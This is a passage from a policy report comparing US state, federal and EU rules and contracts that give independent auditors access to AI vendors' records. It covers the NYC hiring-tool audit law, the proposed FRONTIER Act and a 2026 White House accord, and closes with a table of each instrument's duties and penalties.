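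Earlier drafts of the law gave vendors a reason to volunteer for audits. In one, certification by an approved body was a defense against lawsuits over harm caused by the system. In the next, a certified developer was presumed to have taken reasonable care unless the person suing could show otherwise. In the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. This is fairer to people who have been harmed, since a lenient auditor can't shield a vendor from liability, but it gives vendors much less to gain from an audit.

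The second law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, only registered auditors can sell or conduct audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI product needs to comply with state law. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that the duties fall on the auditor, who must keep the evidence for ten years. Auditors can't assess their own work or negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. Anyone can report misconduct, and the state can remove auditors who break the rules.

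The auditor's report must also describe any material gaps in evidence or access. This is better than the Illinois rule because it lets readers tell whether the auditor found no problems or lacked the information to find them. However, the report goes to the audited company, which doesn't have to publish it. A hiring-tool vendor in California could refuse an audit, or commission one and keep the result private.

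Virginia's HB 797 does not yet give auditors any access. It directs a legislative commission to study how the state could license AI auditors and to recommend a bill. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider the bill in early 2027 if the process works as intended.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 is the most relevant of these laws to the hiring tool, and researchers have measured how well employers comply. The law, enforced since July 2023, lets employers and employment agencies use certain automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The employer or agency must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor compares how often the tool selects or favorably scores people of different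 sexes, races and ethnicities, but doesn't have to examine age, disability, security or the tool's resistance to manipulation.

The duty falls on the employer, though the vendor often holds the data. The law doesn't require the vendor to give the auditor anything, so the employer needs a contract that requires the vendor to share it. A vendor can instead commission one audit using several customers' data. Under the city's rules, an employer can rely on such an audit only if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool.

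Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found published audit reports from 18, or about 5%, and notices to candidates from 13. The other 95% did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool qualifies. An employer that says a recruiter makes every decision can conclude that it needs no audit, and outsiders can't tell whether its claim about the recruiter is true.

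New York City did little to check whether companies were complying with Local Law 144. The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) reports that city officials reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The city relied heavily on complaints, but rejected applicants rarely know which software the employer used.

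The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. Thirty days could therefore cost up to $44,000, which would matter to a small employer if it expected the law to be enforced. A better law would also put duties on the vendor and require employers that decide their tools are exempt to record why.

### The proposed FRONTIER Act

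A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require audits nationwide. The July 2026 version has three tiers, and each includes the duties of the tiers below it. The table is based on the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors.

| Tier | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | A model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Transparency reports and incident reports |
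| Large frontier developer | Also more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over 36 months | A safety framework and a yearly compliance audit, with a redacted report for the public and the government |
| Very large frontier developer | Also more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over 36 months | Ongoing assessment by a licensed verification organization |

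The spending test would cover some companies that the Illinois law does not. A developer that spent $2 billion on AI but earned only $400 million last year would need an audit under the federal bill and not under the state law.

The yearly audit in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would cover the developer's compliance with its own framework. Unlike in Illinois, a new Commerce Department official would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a developer couldn't pass the audit by promising almost nothing.

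The assessment of very large developers would go further, because the licensed organization would judge whether the company's safety measures are adequate. The organization could see unredacted records at any time, and would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours if it found an imminent catastrophic risk. The standard is vague, because risk mitigation is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two competent assessors could easily disagree about whether they do.

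Developers that broke these rules could pay up to $1 million per violation per day. Refusing an audit for 90 days could cost $90 million, compared with at most $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

The FRONTIER Act has not become law. LegiScan (*FRONTIER Act*, 2026) lists it as introduced on July 23 and pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In mid-September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the AI bills approved by committees had reached the House floor.

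The July version would also have stopped states from imposing their own audit requirements on frontier developers. The sponsors have since revised the bill, so the July thresholds and penalties may change before any vote. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the new version leaves stronger state laws in place, as do two rival proposals, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and MONITOR would require approval before each release.

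### Audit rights in contracts

A contract can give an auditor access that no law provides, and for ordinary products it is often the only way to get that access. A large customer can insist on such a contract before buying, but has much less influence once it depends on the product.

The US government is one of the largest customers of AI, and two memos from its Office of Management and Budget set terms for buying it. Memo M-25-22, from April 2025, directs agencies to seek contracts that let them monitor and evaluate a system's performance and risks while they use it. For large language models, Memo M-26-04, from December 2025, requires agencies to obtain an acceptable-use policy; a model, system or data card; user guidance; and a way to report bad outputs. Agencies can also request more where they need it, such as evaluation results and information about changes made after the initial training.

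The second memo carries out an executive order that requires models to be truthful and ideologically neutral, so its purpose is much narrower than that of a safety audit. The order also tells officials to avoid, where practicable, demanding model weights or other sensitive technical data. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke these terms and failed to fix the problem, the vendor may have to pay to remove the system. Neither memo gives independent auditors any rights, but an agency can write such rights into a contract or hire an auditor to exercise the agency's own rights.

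The EU's model clauses for buying AI, updated in March 2025, are more explicit. They are templates for public bodies, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The supplier must provide information showing that it complies, and cooperate with audits by the buyer or on its behalf. The clauses bind a supplier only if the buyer puts them in the contract. They also leave matters such as liability and payment to the rest of the contract, so a buyer that copies only the clauses may have no easy way to penalize a supplier that refuses an audit.

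An employer buying the hiring tool could use a similar clause, provided that it settles a few points these templates may leave open:

- The employer chooses the auditor, and the vendor can object only for a stated reason, such as a conflict of interest.
- The auditor receives named records, including test logs and version histories, and can submit a set number of CVs. The number should be in the thousands if the audit covers bias.
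- The vendor obtains matching rights from the company that supplies its model, or states before the sale which records it can't get.
- The vendor has ten working days to respond to a request. After that, the employer can withhold payment or stop using the tool without a penalty.

The vendor may also reasonably want limits on audits. If 200 customers each send their own auditor, the vendor could spend more time on audits than on the product. One shared audit a year, with extra visits after an incident or a major change, would be a sensible compromise. Customers should jointly choose the auditor, because the vendor could pick a lenient one for all of them.

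### The White House accord

In September 2026, leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House that included outside audits. President Trump called it "morally binding", but its scope and enforcement were unclear, according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026).

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have since agreed to each hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. By the same date, they are to form an internal safety monitoring team and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance by then.

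The auditor deadline falls a year before the one in Illinois, but the published commitments set no date for finishing the audits and don't list the materials the companies must disclose. A company could sign a contract on December 31, give its auditor a few policy documents and still meet the deadline. The auditors would also start a month before the minimum standards are due, so they may at first have little to audit against.

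Companies that want credit for the pledge should publish the auditor's name, the questions, the terms of access and the date of the report. Otherwise, readers will know only that each company has hired an auditor.

### Mandatory or voluntary disclosure

The main argument for mandatory disclosure is that vendors with the most to hide are the least likely to volunteer for an audit. Suppose ten vendors sell hiring tools and three of the tools are badly biased. If only the vendors that expect a good result agree to an audit, the public might see only five reports, all favorable. Many buyers wouldn't notice that the other five vendors had no report, and a cautious buyer who avoided all five would rule out two sound products.

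A vendor can also withdraw voluntary access, as Anthropic could from METR. A voluntary audit can't recover evidence the vendor never recorded. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight begins too late without records made as events happen. This is a good reason for a law to require records even from vendors that nobody is auditing yet, since an auditor investigating an incident will need logs from before it happened.

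Supporters often compare AI audits with financial ones. The Transparency Coalition argues that an auditor's reputation depends on honest work, citing the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's books. But the audits had already failed by then, so the example also shows that a legal requirement and a reputation to protect aren't enough to ensure a sound audit.

The best objection to a mandate is that there is no agreement yet on what a good AI audit is. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) supports the idea of outside assessment but calls it an open technical and policy challenge, because evaluations often fail to measure what they are meant to. A witness for the California Chamber of Commerce called the registry "premature" for similar reasons at a hearing on AB 1405 and warned that questionable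 audits would breed distrust, according to a summary by Citizen Portal, a service that covers public meetings.

There may also be too few qualified auditors. Latham & Watkins points out that financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or the independence the Illinois law requires. If every large developer needs an auditor in the same month, some could hire a poor one.

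A badly designed mandate can make disclosure worse. Illinois fines large developers for breaking their own frameworks but sets no minimum for what a framework must promise, so companies' lawyers have good reason to make each promise as vague as possible. A legal minimum can also become the most a company will provide. METR arguably got more access through its voluntary work inside Anthropic in 2026 than the Illinois law guarantees.

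CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports parts of the FRONTIER Act, the first time it has backed a federal audit requirement. A company that already pays for outside reviews benefits if its rivals have to do the same, and large companies can absorb the cost more easily than small ones, so their support doesn't show that a rule is well designed. Rep. Obernolte's office presented the July bill's single national standard as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules. That would reduce duplicated work, but it wouldn't justify replacing a state audit with a weaker federal one.

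On balance, the case for requiring vendors to disclose information to an auditor is strong, and much stronger than the case for requiring publication of everything the auditor sees. A law can require vendors to keep test logs, show them to a qualified outsider and let that outsider report any refusal without settling the science of AI evaluation, because it can leave the methods open and update them as standards improve. New York City's experience suggests that enforcement matters at least as much as a law's wording, because employers that expect no inspection can decide that the law doesn't apply to them.

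Voluntary access is still valuable for work beyond any legal minimum, such as embedding evaluators or testing a new way to read a model's activations. For ordinary products, a modest duty on vendors to support their customers' audits would probably achieve more than another pledge by frontier companies.

### Comparison of the instruments

The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Instrument and status | Who must disclose | To whom | When | Protection for the vendor | Penalty |
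|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems; in force, duties postponed | Providers | National authorities, and notified bodies for some systems | From December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 | Confidentiality duty; source code only as a last resort | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models; enforceable | Developers | The Commission and experts it appoints | On request, since August 2, 2026 | Confidentiality duty | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
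| EU Code of Practice; voluntary | Developers that sign the safety chapter | Outside evaluators and the AI Office | Before release and while the model is in use | Evaluators agree to protect confidential information | None for breaking the Code itself |
| Illinois Public Act 104-0538; signed | Large frontier developers | An auditor they hire; redacted report to the state and public | Yearly from January 1, 2028 | On-site review, limits on notes, redactions | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
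| California SB 813; signed | No vendor | Not applicable | Criteria for auditors by January 1, 2028 | Not applicable | None for declining an audit |
| California AB 1405; signed | Auditors, about themselves and their audits | The state registry and the audited company | From January 1, 2029 | No duty to publish the audit report | Removal from the registry, referral to the attorney general |
| Virginia HB 797; enacted | No vendor | Not applicable | Licensing bill possible in early 2027 | Not applicable | None |
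| New York City Local Law 144; enforced since July 2023 | Employers and employment agencies | The public, through a summary | An audit within the year before use | Only summary results are public | Up to $500, then $1,500, for each day |
| FRONTIER Act, July version; a bill, since revised | Large and very large frontier developers | Auditors and licensed verifiers; redacted audit report to government and public | First audit within a year of enactment | Redactions | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
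| US federal purchasing memos; in use | Vendors selling AI to agencies | The agency | Before purchase and during use | Agencies avoid demanding weights where practicable | Contract remedies, including removal costs |
| EU model clauses; optional templates | Suppliers whose contract includes them | The public buyer or its auditor | On request | Whatever the contract provides | Whatever the contract provides |
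| White House accord; voluntary | Six AI companies | An external auditor | Hired by December 31, 2026, with no date for a report | The companies negotiate their own terms | None |
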